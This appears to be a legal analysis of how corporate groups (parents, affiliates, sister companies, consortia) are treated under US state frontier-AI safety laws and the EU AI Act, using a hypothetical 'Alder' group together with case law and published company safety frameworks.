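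Suppose Alder Labs gives a new model to Alder Sales in March. The sales staff use it to draft contracts, and the first customers get access in June. The report is due in March if Alder Sales is a third party, and in June if it isn't.

The case for March is that company law treats Alder Sales as a separate legal person. The drafters also defined "affiliate" and could have excluded affiliates from "third party".

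The laws' other uses of "third party" support June. A large developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and its transparency reports must disclose how far third-party evaluators took part. If a sister company counts as a third party, Alder Labs could have Alder Sales' staff test the model and then report a third-party evaluation, which readers would take to mean an evaluation by outsiders. Courts generally presume that a term keeps one meaning throughout a statute, so a third party is probably best read as somebody outside the group.

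The June reading has a loophole if a court applies it too literally. Alder Labs gave the model only to Alder Sales, which isn't a third party. Alder Sales gave it to customers but isn't a frontier developer, so neither company would owe a report. A court is unlikely to accept this argument, because a lab can make a model available to customers through a sister company just as it can through its own website.

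The remaining disagreement is about use within the group between March and June. Large frontier developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, so if Alder Sales' use is internal, the state may learn about the risks but the public won't. This hardly matters for a sales team drafting contracts, but it matters much more if a group with 200,000 employees runs an unreleased model across all its businesses.

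A group might argue both that a sister company isn't a third party, so no public report is due, and that the sister company's use isn't the lab's own internal use, so no confidential summary is due. New York's office could prevent this with a rule that treats every use inside a group as either third-party or internal use.

### Whether a whole group can be the developer

In New York and Illinois, the "person" that trains a model can be an individual, a company, a joint venture or a "group of persons acting in concert". California's definitions, as Counsel Stack reproduces them, don't include one for "person", so the argument about acting in concert is much weaker there.

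Suppose Alder Holdings pays for a training run, Alder Compute supplies the chips and Alder Labs' researchers do the training. An attorney general could argue that the three companies acted in concert and that together they are the frontier developer. If that argument succeeded, all three would have to make sure that someone publishes the framework. If the lab had no money, the state could try to collect a fine from the richest of the three.

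The structure of the laws indicates that common ownership alone does not make a corporate group one person. If it did, the group's revenue would already be that person's revenue, and adding the affiliates' revenue would be unnecessary. The affiliate definition also treats a controlling company and the company it controls as two persons.

A frontier developer is somebody who trains a model, so acting in concert must mean acting together in the training. Alder Sales is therefore outside the group of persons. Alder Compute is probably outside it too if it only rents out chips, because otherwise Birch Cloud and every other supplier of computing power could be a developer. Alder Holdings is more likely to be in the group if its executives choose the training data, approve each stage of the training run and decide when to stop. This is close to the US Supreme Court's approach in *Bestfoods*, in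 which a parent company is liable for a plant that it runs itself.

The phrase "acting in concert" may be more useful outside ordinary corporate groups. Two unrelated labs that train a model together are a natural example. The phrase might also cover a company that splits one training run between two subsidiaries to keep each below the computing threshold.

The affiliate clause could also affect the joint venture with Cedar and Dogwood. An affiliate is a "person controlling" the developer, and in New York and Illinois two owners acting in concert can be one person. If Cedar and Dogwood run the lab together, their combined revenue would count, bringing the total to $740 million and making the lab a large frontier developer. The same result would follow in California only if the state's affiliate definition were read to include joint control.

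None of this explains how a group would comply. A corporate group has no website of its own for publishing a framework and no bank account for paying a fine. The attorney general would presumably sue the members, but the New York and Illinois laws don't specify whether each member would owe the whole fine. These gaps may make courts reluctant to apply the affiliate clause to a corporate group, except where the companies actually trained the model together.

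The choice of company also affects employees. California and Illinois forbid a frontier developer to retaliate against staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report serious dangers or violations. If the safety team works for Alder Holdings, any retaliation would probably come from Alder Holdings, which isn't a frontier developer unless the argument about acting in concert succeeds. Both states have general whistleblower laws that may still protect them. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

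### Ownership statements in New York and Illinois

A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement and payment of its share of the office's costs. The statement gives the developer's names, addresses and contact people. It also lists owners, under two rules:

- If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately or closely held, the statement lists everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of the developer. It also lists former owners at that level from the past five years.
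- If the parent is publicly traded, the statement lists everyone who beneficially owns 50% or more of the developer.

A beneficial owner is, roughly, whoever benefits from or controls the shares, even if they are held in another name. If Alder Holdings is a private company, the lab's statement has to show Alder Holdings with 60% and Birch Cloud with 26%. If Alder Holdings is listed on a stock exchange, then under the 50% rule the statement would show only Alder Holdings.

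The statement may still have to name Birch. The 5% rule applies if the developer *or* its ultimate parent is privately or closely held. Alder Labs isn't on the stock market and has few owners, so it is closely held whatever its parent is. Both rules therefore apply, and Birch has to be named. The drafters may not have intended this, since it would leave the 50% rule with little effect. The office can resolve this, because the statement must contain whatever information the office requires.

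Even a full list of owners wouldn't prove who controls the lab. The statute doesn't require labs to disclose sister companies, affiliates' revenue, board seats, vetoes or contracts. A lab that thinks it is below $500 million in revenue doesn't file a statement, so the office can't use the statements to find a lab that has misjudged who its affiliates are.

The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes or ownership of the frontier model is transferred. Ownership of the model is separate from ownership of the company. If Alder Labs assigns its model to another Alder company, it has to file again even though the model stays within the group. If Alder Holdings sells the whole lab to Cedar, Alder Labs still owns the model but has to file again because the list of owners has changed.

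A sale of the model alone could leave no company required to report incidents involving it. Suppose Cedar, which has never trained a model, buys this one outright. The purchase doesn't make Cedar a frontier developer, because the definition depends on training, though Cedar might become one by training the model further. Alder Labs, which trained the model, must report incidents involving "its" frontier models, but it could argue that this model is no longer its own.

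Cedar might face one penalty. New York's office can fine "any person" $1,000 a day for developing, deploying or operating a "large frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure on file. Read literally, this could also cover Alder Sales if it offers the lab's model to customers while the lab has failed to file. But the act never defines a large frontier model, and only large frontier developers have to file, so a company that hasn't trained a model has a decent defence.

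Illinois has nearly identical rules, including the overlap between 5% and 50% and the daily fine. It requires developers to renew the statement every year and file it with the state's emergency management agency. California doesn't require a statement.

New York opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that neither the act nor the state's announcement named a covered company. The office must publish a list of the developers that file. That list should show which company in each group considers itself the developer, which outsiders now often have to guess.

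### Who may audit an Illinois developer

Only Illinois requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. The developer may not use an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the audit's result.

The rule bars Birch Cloud from auditing Alder Labs because Birch owns 26% of Alder Labs. But the rule doesn't mention affiliates. Read literally, it would allow an audit firm that is 40% owned by Alder Holdings, the parent of Alder Labs, to audit Alder Labs, as long as neither the firm nor Alder Labs owns any of the other. Alder Holdings could still put pressure on both companies.

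The requirement that the audit be independent might still disqualify the firm. The auditor must also describe how it manages conflicts of interest, so the arrangement might appear in the published report. But the act already defines affiliates, so extending the ban to them would have been easy.

The audit also covers only the section on frameworks, transparency reports and related duties. Incident reports and the ownership statement are in other sections, so the developer doesn't need an independent check of what it has told the state about its owners.

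### Whether a parent can file for its lab

All three laws require the developer to file reports, publish a framework and make disclosures, and to publish the documents on "its" website. None of them lets a parent do this in place of an affiliate. If two labs in a group have each trained a frontier model, each lab is a developer and must file and publish its own documents.

The laws don't list a parent company's filing as a substitute, but they do allow other shortcuts. A developer can put its transparency report inside a longer document, such as a system card, which describes a model and its tests. It can also meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that the state has approved, and Illinois extends this option to its whole act.

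A parent's lawyers can write the documents, and two labs can adopt the same text. But each lab has to adopt the framework as its own, because a large developer must "write, implement, [and] comply with" it and can be fined for breaking it. A link from the lab's website to a group policy might be enough if the policy covers every required topic and the lab follows it. Relying on a policy that exists only on the parent's website is riskier.

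The New York and Illinois rules on publicly traded owners come closest to imposing a filing duty on a parent company. They require the "owner" to file the list of 50% holders but do not specify who the owner is. The word probably means the developer, as owner of the model, because the list is part of the developer's statement.

New York also came close to using affiliation in its rules on incident reports. When Hochul signed the original bill, she announced an agreement on changes in a memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* quotes. One change would have let a developer describe the limits of its knowledge when it reported an incident involving a model that an "unaffiliated third party" had modified.

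That sentence isn't in the final statute. The omission matters little to a developer whose customer has modified a model, because the developer's reporting deadline starts running only once it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so, and it can amend its report later. New York also preserves a large developer's right to argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm. However, the sentence would have drawn a useful distinction, because a lab could have pleaded ignorance of what an outside customer did to its model but not of what a sister company did.

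Without that line, a group can gain time by keeping its companies apart. Suppose a customer tells Alder Sales on Monday morning that the model has caused a death, and Alder Sales tells Alder Labs on Friday morning. New York's 72 hours run from when the *developer* learns the facts. The report is due the following Monday if only the lab's knowledge counts, but was due on Thursday if Alder Sales' knowledge counts as the lab's. A court might well treat Alder Sales as the lab's agent, but none of the three acts includes a rule that an affiliate's knowledge counts. The simplest fix would be to require affiliates that sell or operate a model to report incidents to its developer immediately.

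### Fines that don't grow with the group

California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The penalty depends on how serious the violation is, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

The laws count affiliates' revenue in determining whether a developer is large, but not in setting the maximum fine. For the retailer's lab, which has $5 million of its own revenue, a $1 million fine is a fifth of annual revenue, but it is only about 0.003% of the group's. If the retailer made the decision that broke the law, the fine itself is too small to deter it, though the bad publicity might.

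Both California and New York considered larger penalties. An earlier version of SB 53 had a maximum of $10 million, and earlier versions of the RAISE Act would have started at $10 million and risen to $30 million. These were also fixed sums, so they would have had the same weakness. Scaling the maximum with the combined revenue of the developer and its affiliates would fix this. It would need no new definition, because the laws already require that total for the $500 million test.

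Even with such a change, the lab would still owe the fine and might not be able to pay it. New York is at least preparing to enforce the law as it stands. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that Attorney General Letitia James had announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, six weeks before the law takes effect.

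## When a parent company makes safety statements for its group

California requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework and follow it (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). But most published frameworks carry names like Google or Amazon, which can mean a brand, a single company or a group of several hundred companies, so anyone who wants to enforce a promise has to know which company made it.

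### The names on six companies' frameworks

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, companies voluntarily agreed to publish a framework for evaluating and managing severe AI risks, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In 2025 the EU introduced its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act.

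| Company | Name on the framework | Models covered | EU Code of Practice | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Google DeepMind | Google | Google's frontier models | Google signed | Google signed |
| Meta | Meta | Meta's frontier models, open or closed | Refused | Meta signed |
| Amazon | Amazon | Frontier models that Amazon developed | Amazon signed | Amazon signed |
| Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft's most capable models | Microsoft signed | Microsoft signed |
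| OpenAI | OpenAI OpCo LLC and OpenAI Ireland Limited | Frontier models under California law, and systemic-risk models under EU law | OpenAI signed | OpenAI signed |
| Anthropic | Anthropic | All public models, and internal ones that pose significantly greater risks | Anthropic signed | Anthropic signed |

OpenAI is the most specific about which legal entity is responsible. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on May 28 (OpenAI, 2026), makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's law. It makes OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides the group's most capable models in the EU, responsible for complying with the Code of Practice.

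So regulators in Sacramento and Brussels know which company to contact, but it is less clear that the Irish company could do what they ask. Its board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes, but the framework doesn't explicitly give that board the power to stop a release. Material changes to the framework go to the Irish board and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit at the top of the group. A subsidiary in this position may need its parent's staff, whom it can't direct, to perform its duty.

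Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses the name Google, and its glossary defines an external deployment as a release to entities outside Google and an internal one as a release only for Google employees. Google's parent, Alphabet, also owns the self-driving car company Waymo. If Google gave a new model to Waymo, the release would be external on a narrow reading of "Google" and arguably internal if the name covers everything Alphabet owns. The difference matters because Google's full check for dangerous capabilities comes before a model's first external deployment. The April 2026 version added a three-sentence description of Google's internal governance that names no officer, committee or company.

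Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, updated in April 2026, does name the responsible posts. A Director of Alignment and Risk runs the assessments under a Chief AI Officer, and the board provides oversight. But one passage lets either officer approve a model for deployment, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades AI companies on safety, criticized the frameworks of five big developers, including Meta, for sometimes lacking "clear decision authority".

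Under Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, any test result above a danger threshold goes to the senior vice president for the model team, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Amazon's senior leadership then decides whether to release the model. The framework covers models "developed by Amazon", such as the Nova models described in Amazon's report to the OECD. This excludes other labs' models that Amazon sells through its cloud, and may also exclude a model that another company finished before Amazon bought it.

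Microsoft's framework has the same title as OpenAI's, so it is easy to cite the wrong company. Microsoft's is one of twelve policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

Anthropic makes its voluntary promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet California's law. Under the policy, a Responsible Scaling Officer checks that major contracts, including deployment partnerships, are consistent with it. This review is useful because a badly drafted contract with a reseller could undo a promise Anthropic has made about its own models.

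The lists of signatories are no more exact than the frameworks, since the European Commission's list for the Code and the British government's list for Seoul both use everyday company names. Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) lists Google DeepMind as a signatory, while the government's list has Google. Meta's position on the Code is clear, as MLex's *Anthropic to sign EU AI Act’s code of practice for AI models* (2025) reported that Meta had said it wouldn't sign.

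### What a group-wide statement gains and hides

Suppose Alder Holdings owns a second lab and announces that "Alder tests every frontier model before release". If both labs have to use the same danger thresholds, nobody can get around them by moving a risky project to the other lab. A group-wide policy also covers a sister company that stores the model weights, which a framework written for one lab might overlook. And it makes the parent's chief executive accountable. The chief executive can delay a launch that Alder Sales has promised to customers, which the head of a lab may not have the power to do.

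Readers can't tell from the announcement who does the testing. Perhaps nine people at Alder Labs test the group's models and the second lab has no testers at all. An outsider who reads only the parent's statement would think the two labs were equally careful. The parent can easily fix this by naming, for each model, the company that trained it, the company that tested it and the person who approved its release.

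Buying or selling a lab causes a different problem. If Alder buys a lab whose model is already on sale, a promise to test "every frontier model before release" can't be true of that model, so the statement needs a date by which Alder will have tested it. If Alder promises to keep monitoring the lab's models and later sells the lab to Cedar, Cedar hasn't made that promise. For example, xAI signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 and has since become part of SpaceX, which didn't sign them.

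It may also be impossible to sue the company that made the statement. The Seoul commitments are voluntary, and no body enforces them. California's law bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and bars large frontier developers from misleading people about how well they follow their frameworks. Neither rule covers Alder Holdings' announcement, because Alder Holdings hasn't trained a model. Consumer-protection or securities law might cover it, but a claimant would usually have to prove more than a broken promise.

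None of this matters much when the group's parent company also trains the models, because its statement is then the developer's statement.

### When an EU subsidiary can rely on its parent's report

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive has detailed rules on when one company can report for another. Amendments that took effect in March 2026 limit its reporting duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in net turnover. A parent must report for its group if the group as a whole exceeds both figures. Member states have until March 2027 to put the changes into national law.

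A subsidiary large enough to report can still skip its own sustainability report if it meets these conditions:

- Its parent's consolidated report covers the subsidiary and all of the subsidiary's own subsidiaries.
- The parent's report follows the EU's reporting standards. A parent outside the EU can instead use standards that the European Commission has accepted as equivalent.
- The subsidiary's own management report names the parent and its registered office, links to the parent's report and the assurance opinion on it, and states that the subsidiary is using the exemption.

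A parent outside the EU must also publish its report and the assurance opinion under the rules of the subsidiary's country. The parent or the subsidiary must disclose how far the subsidiary's activities count as environmentally sustainable under EU rules. The original 2022 directive did not give the exemption to large subsidiaries listed on an EU exchange, so a listed subsidiary has to check how its country now treats that exclusion.

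Two of the parent's duties would be worth copying for AI. The parent must list the subsidiaries that are using the exemption, and it must explain separately any subsidiary's risks or impacts that differ significantly from the group's. Without the second duty, a group could hide one heavily polluting factory by averaging its figures with those of fifty clean ones. A group could similarly hide the risks of its one lab training frontier models by combining them with those of ten companies using small models.

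A parent's statements can also miss companies that join the group mid-year. EFRAG, which advises the European Commission on reporting standards, proposed in December 2025 to let a parent leave a newly acquired subsidiary out until the following year's report. A year's delay is tolerable for most sustainability figures but far too long for a lab that is already selling a dangerous model.

An AI law could adapt the exemption fairly easily. Alder Holdings would publish one framework, list both labs in it and describe separately any lab whose models are more dangerous. Each lab would link to the framework and state that it relies on that document. The exemption should cover only the duty to publish, as it does in the EU, where a subsidiary exempt from reporting still has to obey environmental law. Each Alder lab would still have to make sure that its models are tested and its incidents reported.

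### When the parent runs the facility itself

A parent company's own conduct can make it liable even when its reports do not. *Bestfoods*, the case about CPC and its subsidiary Ott's chemical plant, gives the most useful account of which conduct makes a parent liable under American law.

CPC bought the Ott chemical business in Michigan in 1965 through a wholly owned subsidiary, which sold the plant in 1972. The sale didn't end the dispute over who had operated the plant, and the federal government sued over the clean-up in 1989.

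Several people held posts at both CPC and Ott. The Supreme Court accepted that such people "change hats" and presumed that they were acting for Ott when they did Ott's business. It also said that a parent can monitor its subsidiary's performance, supervise its budget and set general policies without becoming liable. So a group safety policy alone wouldn't have made CPC an operator.

The Court described three situations in which a parent might be operating a plant directly:

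- The parent runs the plant alongside the subsidiary, as in a joint venture.
- Somebody with posts at both companies departs so far from normal practice that they are really acting for the parent.
- Somebody who works only for the parent manages the plant.

The Court sent the case back to the lower courts because of the last possibility. CPC's director of governmental and environmental affairs, G.R.D. Williams, had no post at Ott, but he took a prominent part in how the plant dealt with its toxic waste. The Court didn't decide whether this made CPC an operator and left the lower courts to examine what Williams had done.

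For Alder Holdings, the paperwork matters less than who gives an instruction and on whose behalf. If its head of safety also sits on the lab's board and votes there to delay a model, a court would presume that the vote was cast on the lab's behalf. If the same person has no post at the lab but tells its engineers which tests to skip, Alder Holdings' position is much closer to CPC's with Williams.

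*Bestfoods* is seriously limited as a precedent because the Court was interpreting the word "operator". The duties in the state AI laws depend on training instead, so a parent that does no training may fall outside them, however much it interferes with the lab's testing.

### When published policies support a duty of care

English negligence law gives more weight to what a parent publishes. In *Vedanta*, 1,826 villagers said that waste from the Nchanga copper mine had poisoned their water and land. They sued in England against Konkola Copper Mines, the Zambian company that ran the mine, and Vedanta, which owned most of Konkola's shares. In April 2019 the UK Supreme Court held that the villagers had a real case against Vedanta to try, which was all they had to show at that stage.

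Vedanta's publications helped the claimants. In a sustainability report, the company had stressed that its board oversaw all its subsidiaries, and had discussed problems with discharges from the Zambian mines. There was also evidence that Vedanta had provided environmental training and management services to the mining company.

Lord Briggs, who wrote the judgment, described several ways group policies can make a parent liable. A parent may write a policy with a dangerous mistake in it, which the subsidiary then follows. It may train the subsidiary's staff in a group policy, supervise them and enforce the policy. Or it may publicly claim to supervise its subsidiaries and then fail to do so, and that failure can itself breach a responsibility the parent took on.

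*Okpabi v Shell* (2021) looked more closely at how a large group works. More than 40,000 people from the Ogale and Bille communities in the Niger Delta sued Shell's Nigerian subsidiary and its parent, then called Royal Dutch Shell, over oil spills from pipelines the subsidiary operated. The Court of Appeal had dismissed the claim against the parent by two votes to one, partly because the majority thought that policies applying to every Shell company didn't show control over the Nigerian subsidiary.

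The UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. In the judgment, Lord Hamblen rejected any general rule that issuing group policies can never create a duty of care. He also criticised the Court of Appeal for in effect trying the case on the documents before Shell had disclosed its internal ones, which might show who made the decisions. The claimants already had some evidence that Shell organised its management by line of business rather than by company, with senior people at the parent responsible for safety and environmental performance across the group.

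As in *Vedanta*, the question was how far the parent had taken over, supervised or advised on the relevant activity. The parent could do this for a single activity, such as pipeline safety, while the subsidiary managed everything else.

This applies closely to AI groups. Suppose Alder Holdings, a parent company, publishes a safety framework, and its committee reviews every test result and approves every release. If a model later causes injuries, the claimants will quote the framework to show that Alder Holdings had taken charge of testing. Removing the committee might not help if the framework stayed on the website, because Alder Holdings would still be claiming to supervise.

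But both rulings decided only that the claims could go ahead, not that a parent was liable. Vedanta settled in 2021 without admitting liability. The *Okpabi* claims were still awaiting a 2027 trial when Shell sold its Nigerian subsidiary in March 2025. The parent remained in the case after the sale because the claim against it concerns its own conduct. Claimants who prove a duty of care must also show that the parent was careless and that its carelessness caused their harm. Causation could be the hardest part to prove when several companies have altered an AI model.

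American courts have usually required more than a safety policy to hold a parent company liable. In *Muniz v. National Can* (1984), a worker at a Puerto Rican subsidiary sued the parent company over exposure to lead. The parent had given the subsidiary general safety guidelines, but a federal appeals court held that this wasn't enough, because the parent hadn't taken over primary responsibility for safety at the plant. The committee's minutes would therefore be more useful evidence for a US claimant than the published framework.

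### Whether liability discourages supervision

Company lawyers object that if supervising a lab can create a duty of care and ignoring it doesn't, the safest advice to Alder Holdings is to ignore the lab. The parent would then disband its safety committee, publish nothing and leave testing to a lab with less money and experience. A law meant to protect the people most at risk from the model would leave them worse off.

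The objection is partly right, because neither *Vedanta* nor *Okpabi* makes a parent liable merely for staying passive and silent. But a parent can't easily stay silent about AI safety when customers, investors and governments keep asking about it, and once it claims to supervise, it faces less legal risk if it actually does. A parent with a duty of care also isn't liable for every accident. If its committee reviews the tests competently, the records of those reviews are its best defence.

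In *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), the economists Pat Akey and Ian Appel used *Bestfoods* as a natural experiment, because the ruling gave parents more protection from liability in some parts of the United States. They found that toxic emissions from the affected subsidiaries rose by 5% to 9%. The subsidiaries seem to have invested less in pollution control, since the evidence didn't point to higher production as the cause.

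Pollution rose when parent companies gained more protection from liability. If fear of liability had been the main reason parents avoided supervising, that protection should have led to better supervision and less pollution. Chemical emissions are easier to measure than the care a lab takes over testing, so we can infer little about AI from the size of the effect. But the increase is a good reason to doubt that shielding parents would make their labs safer.

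Legislators can also require parent companies to supervise their subsidiaries, so that parents can't reduce their legal risk by staying passive. France has done this since 2017 for companies with at least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide, counting their subsidiaries. The parent must publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious harm to human rights, health, safety and the environment. The plan must cover the companies the parent controls and the suppliers and subcontractors with which it has an established relationship. An equivalent duty for AI could require Alder Holdings to give the lab enough money and staff to test its models, and forbid it from overruling the lab's decision to withhold a model.

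## The EU AI Act: providers, suppliers and corporate groups

The EU AI Act gives most of its duties to the "provider" of an AI model or product, and a parent company doesn't become a provider just because its subsidiary is one. The corporate group matters in only a few parts of the Act, where it affects which authority supervises a product and how large some fines can be.

### What makes a company a provider

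A company is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many kinds of task, if it both develops the model or has someone else develop it and places the model on the EU market under its own name or trademark. This applies even if the company gives the model away.

Placing a model on the market means being the first to supply it there in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives examples, including a download, a cloud service, a copy on a customer's own machines and a chatbot that contains the model. Internal use also counts if it is essential to a service for outsiders or affects people's rights in the EU. If Alder Sales used an unreleased model to sort its European job applicants, that would probably count, but using it to tidy up internal memos probably wouldn't.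 Under the US state laws, a similar question depends on the term "third party", which they don't define.

A model is normally general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its provider must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Its provider must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

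Neither threshold depends on revenue, so a small lab in a rich group can fall under the heavier duties without an affiliate clause like those in California, New York and Illinois. The 10^25 threshold is also a tenth of the American one.

These duties began in August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The Commission's power to fine model providers began on August 2, 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

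In the Alder group, which company is the provider depends on how the companies arrange their business. If Alder Labs develops a model on its own initiative and markets it under its own name, and Alder Sales only signs up the customers, the lab is the provider. If Alder Sales instead orders the model from the lab and markets it as its own, Alder Sales is the provider, even though it has no researchers. Under the US state laws, the lab would be the developer in both cases because it trained the model.

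A shared brand makes it harder to identify the provider. Suppose Alder Holdings owns the Alder trademark and lets both subsidiaries use it. The definition requires a provider to use "its own name or trademark", and the group's lawyers could argue about whose trademark it is. The Commission's examples concern who developed the model and who supplied it, so they don't help much here.

### Authorised representatives and rebranded systems

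A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. The representative keeps the model's technical documentation and answers requests from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on models. Providers of free, open-source models don't need a representative unless the model poses systemic risk.

The representative can be a subsidiary or a hired firm, but the foreign company remains the provider and must still test the model. An American group with an Irish subsidiary can therefore appoint it as representative, which is a fairly small role, or make it the provider, which is a very large one. OpenAI's framework makes its Irish company the provider.

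The Act has separate rules for AI systems, the finished products that companies build around models. The strictest apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or decide which emergency patients a hospital treats first. Under Article 25, a distributor, importer, deployer or other company becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of these situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract can divide the duties differently.
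- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

A hospital that used Alder's general chatbot to rank emergency patients would be in the last situation. It would have a provider's duties for the triage system, while Alder Labs would remain the provider of the underlying model.

Whether rebranding makes a company a provider depends on whether it rebrands a model or a high-risk system. If Birch Cloud sells Alder's model as "Birch Model", the new name alone shouldn't make Birch the model's provider, because Birch hasn't developed the model or had it developed. But if Birch puts its name on Alder's high-risk hiring software, it becomes the software's provider.

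The hospital will need Alder's help to meet its new duties. In July 2026, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) strengthened the rules on such help. The original provider must give the new provider enough technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failures, and give it access for testing where necessary. Regulators can fine a company that refuses.

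The duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Alder will presumably include that restriction in every contract. A separate rule requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information and access the suppliers will provide. The hospital could ask Alder for such an agreement, but Alder might refuse, even if that meant losing the customer.

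The high-risk rules will apply from December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Who provides a model that several companies handle

The Commission's guidelines cover cases involving more than one company. They aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can give a final interpretation of the Act. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a company that disagrees with them should expect to argue its case in court.

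| What happens | Provider of the model |
|---|---|
| Alder Labs develops a model and markets it | Alder Labs |
| Alder Labs develops a model for a bank, and the bank markets it | The bank |
| Alder Labs uploads its model to another company's online repository | Alder Labs |
| A consortium has its members develop a model, then markets it | Usually the coordinator, but possibly the consortium |
| Alder Labs supplies a model to a software maker in the EU, which builds it into a product | Alder Labs |
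| Alder Labs supplies the model outside the EU, and the software maker sells the product in the EU | Alder Labs |
| The same, but Alder Labs has clearly excluded the EU | The software maker |

The bank is the provider even if none of its staff has ever trained a model. This is defensible because the bank orders the model, can insist on seeing the test results before it pays, and decides whether to release it. But it has to negotiate these rights in advance. If the contract doesn't require Alder Labs to hand over its training records, the bank may have to document a training run it knows almost nothing about.

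The same rule applies within a corporate group. If Alder Holdings ordered a model from Alder Labs and marketed it under its own name, Alder Holdings would have to evaluate the model. With a staff of a few dozen lawyers and accountants, it would need the lab to do the work. Alder Holdings would at least find it hard to argue that safety was only the lab's responsibility.

**The consortium** is the least settled case. Suppose Cedar, Dogwood and a university develop a model together, and the university coordinates the project. The Commission would usually treat the university as the provider, even if Cedar holds the weights and Dogwood holds the funds. But the Commission says it will assess each case separately, so it could treat the consortium itself as the provider. A loose consortium may have no bank account from which to pay a fine, and New York and Illinois have the same problem with a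 "group of persons acting in concert". The members would be wise to agree at the start who can stop a release, and to make that member the coordinator.

The software maker in the EU is responsible for its product, and Alder Labs is responsible for the model inside it. If Alder Labs builds a chatbot on its own model, it is responsible for both the chatbot and the model.

**Supply outside the EU** can make a lab a provider even if it has no European customers. Suppose Alder Labs supplies its model to a software maker in Texas, which builds it into a product and sells the product in Germany. The Commission considers the model to be on the EU market as soon as the product is, and it considers Alder Labs the model's provider. Otherwise, companies could bring models into the EU inside foreign products without anyone having to comply with the model rules.

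Alder Labs can avoid this by excluding use and distribution in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must also cover products that other companies intend to sell there. If the Texan company sells in Germany anyway, it becomes the provider of both the product and the model. It would have to publish a summary of training data it has probably never seen. If the model posed systemic risk, the company would also have to evaluate and secure it, perhaps without having the weights.

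The Texan company could hardly do any of this without Alder's help, so in practice the exclusion works as a ban on selling in the EU, and the company that ignores the ban carries the risk. That seems reasonable to me except in corporate groups, where the company that writes the exclusion and the company that ignores it can have the same owner.

Suppose Alder Labs supplies the model to Alder Sales in California under a contract that excludes the EU, and Alder Sales then sells it in a product in France. A literal reading of the guidelines would make Alder Sales the provider and leave Alder Labs with no duties. The Commission could answer that an exclusion isn't "unequivocal" when one parent controls both companies and has planned the French launch. The guidelines have no rule for related companies, but the Commission can judge each case on its facts, and it would have good reason to do so here.

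### How much retraining makes a customer the provider

Under the Commission's test, a company that retrains somebody else's model becomes the provider of the new version if the retraining uses more than a third as much computation as training the original did.

Suppose Alder Labs used 6 × 10^25 operations to train its model, and the maker of hospital software fine-tunes it with another 5 × 10^24:

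```
One third of the original:  6 × 10^25 / 3  =  2 × 10^25
The software maker used:                      5 × 10^24   (about 8% of the original)
```

The software maker is well below the threshold, so it isn't the provider of the modified model. But it can only do this sum if it knows how much computation Alder used. If it can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold:

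- For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

The software maker's 5 × 10^24 operations exceed the first of these figures, so its fine-tuning makes it a provider if Alder keeps its training figure secret, but not if Alder discloses it. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations always has a true threshold above the fallback, so a customer that retrains one without knowing its training figure faces a lower threshold for becoming a provider. The customer should ask for the figure before it signs the contract.

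A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model without systemic risk has to document only its own changes and the data it added. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties.

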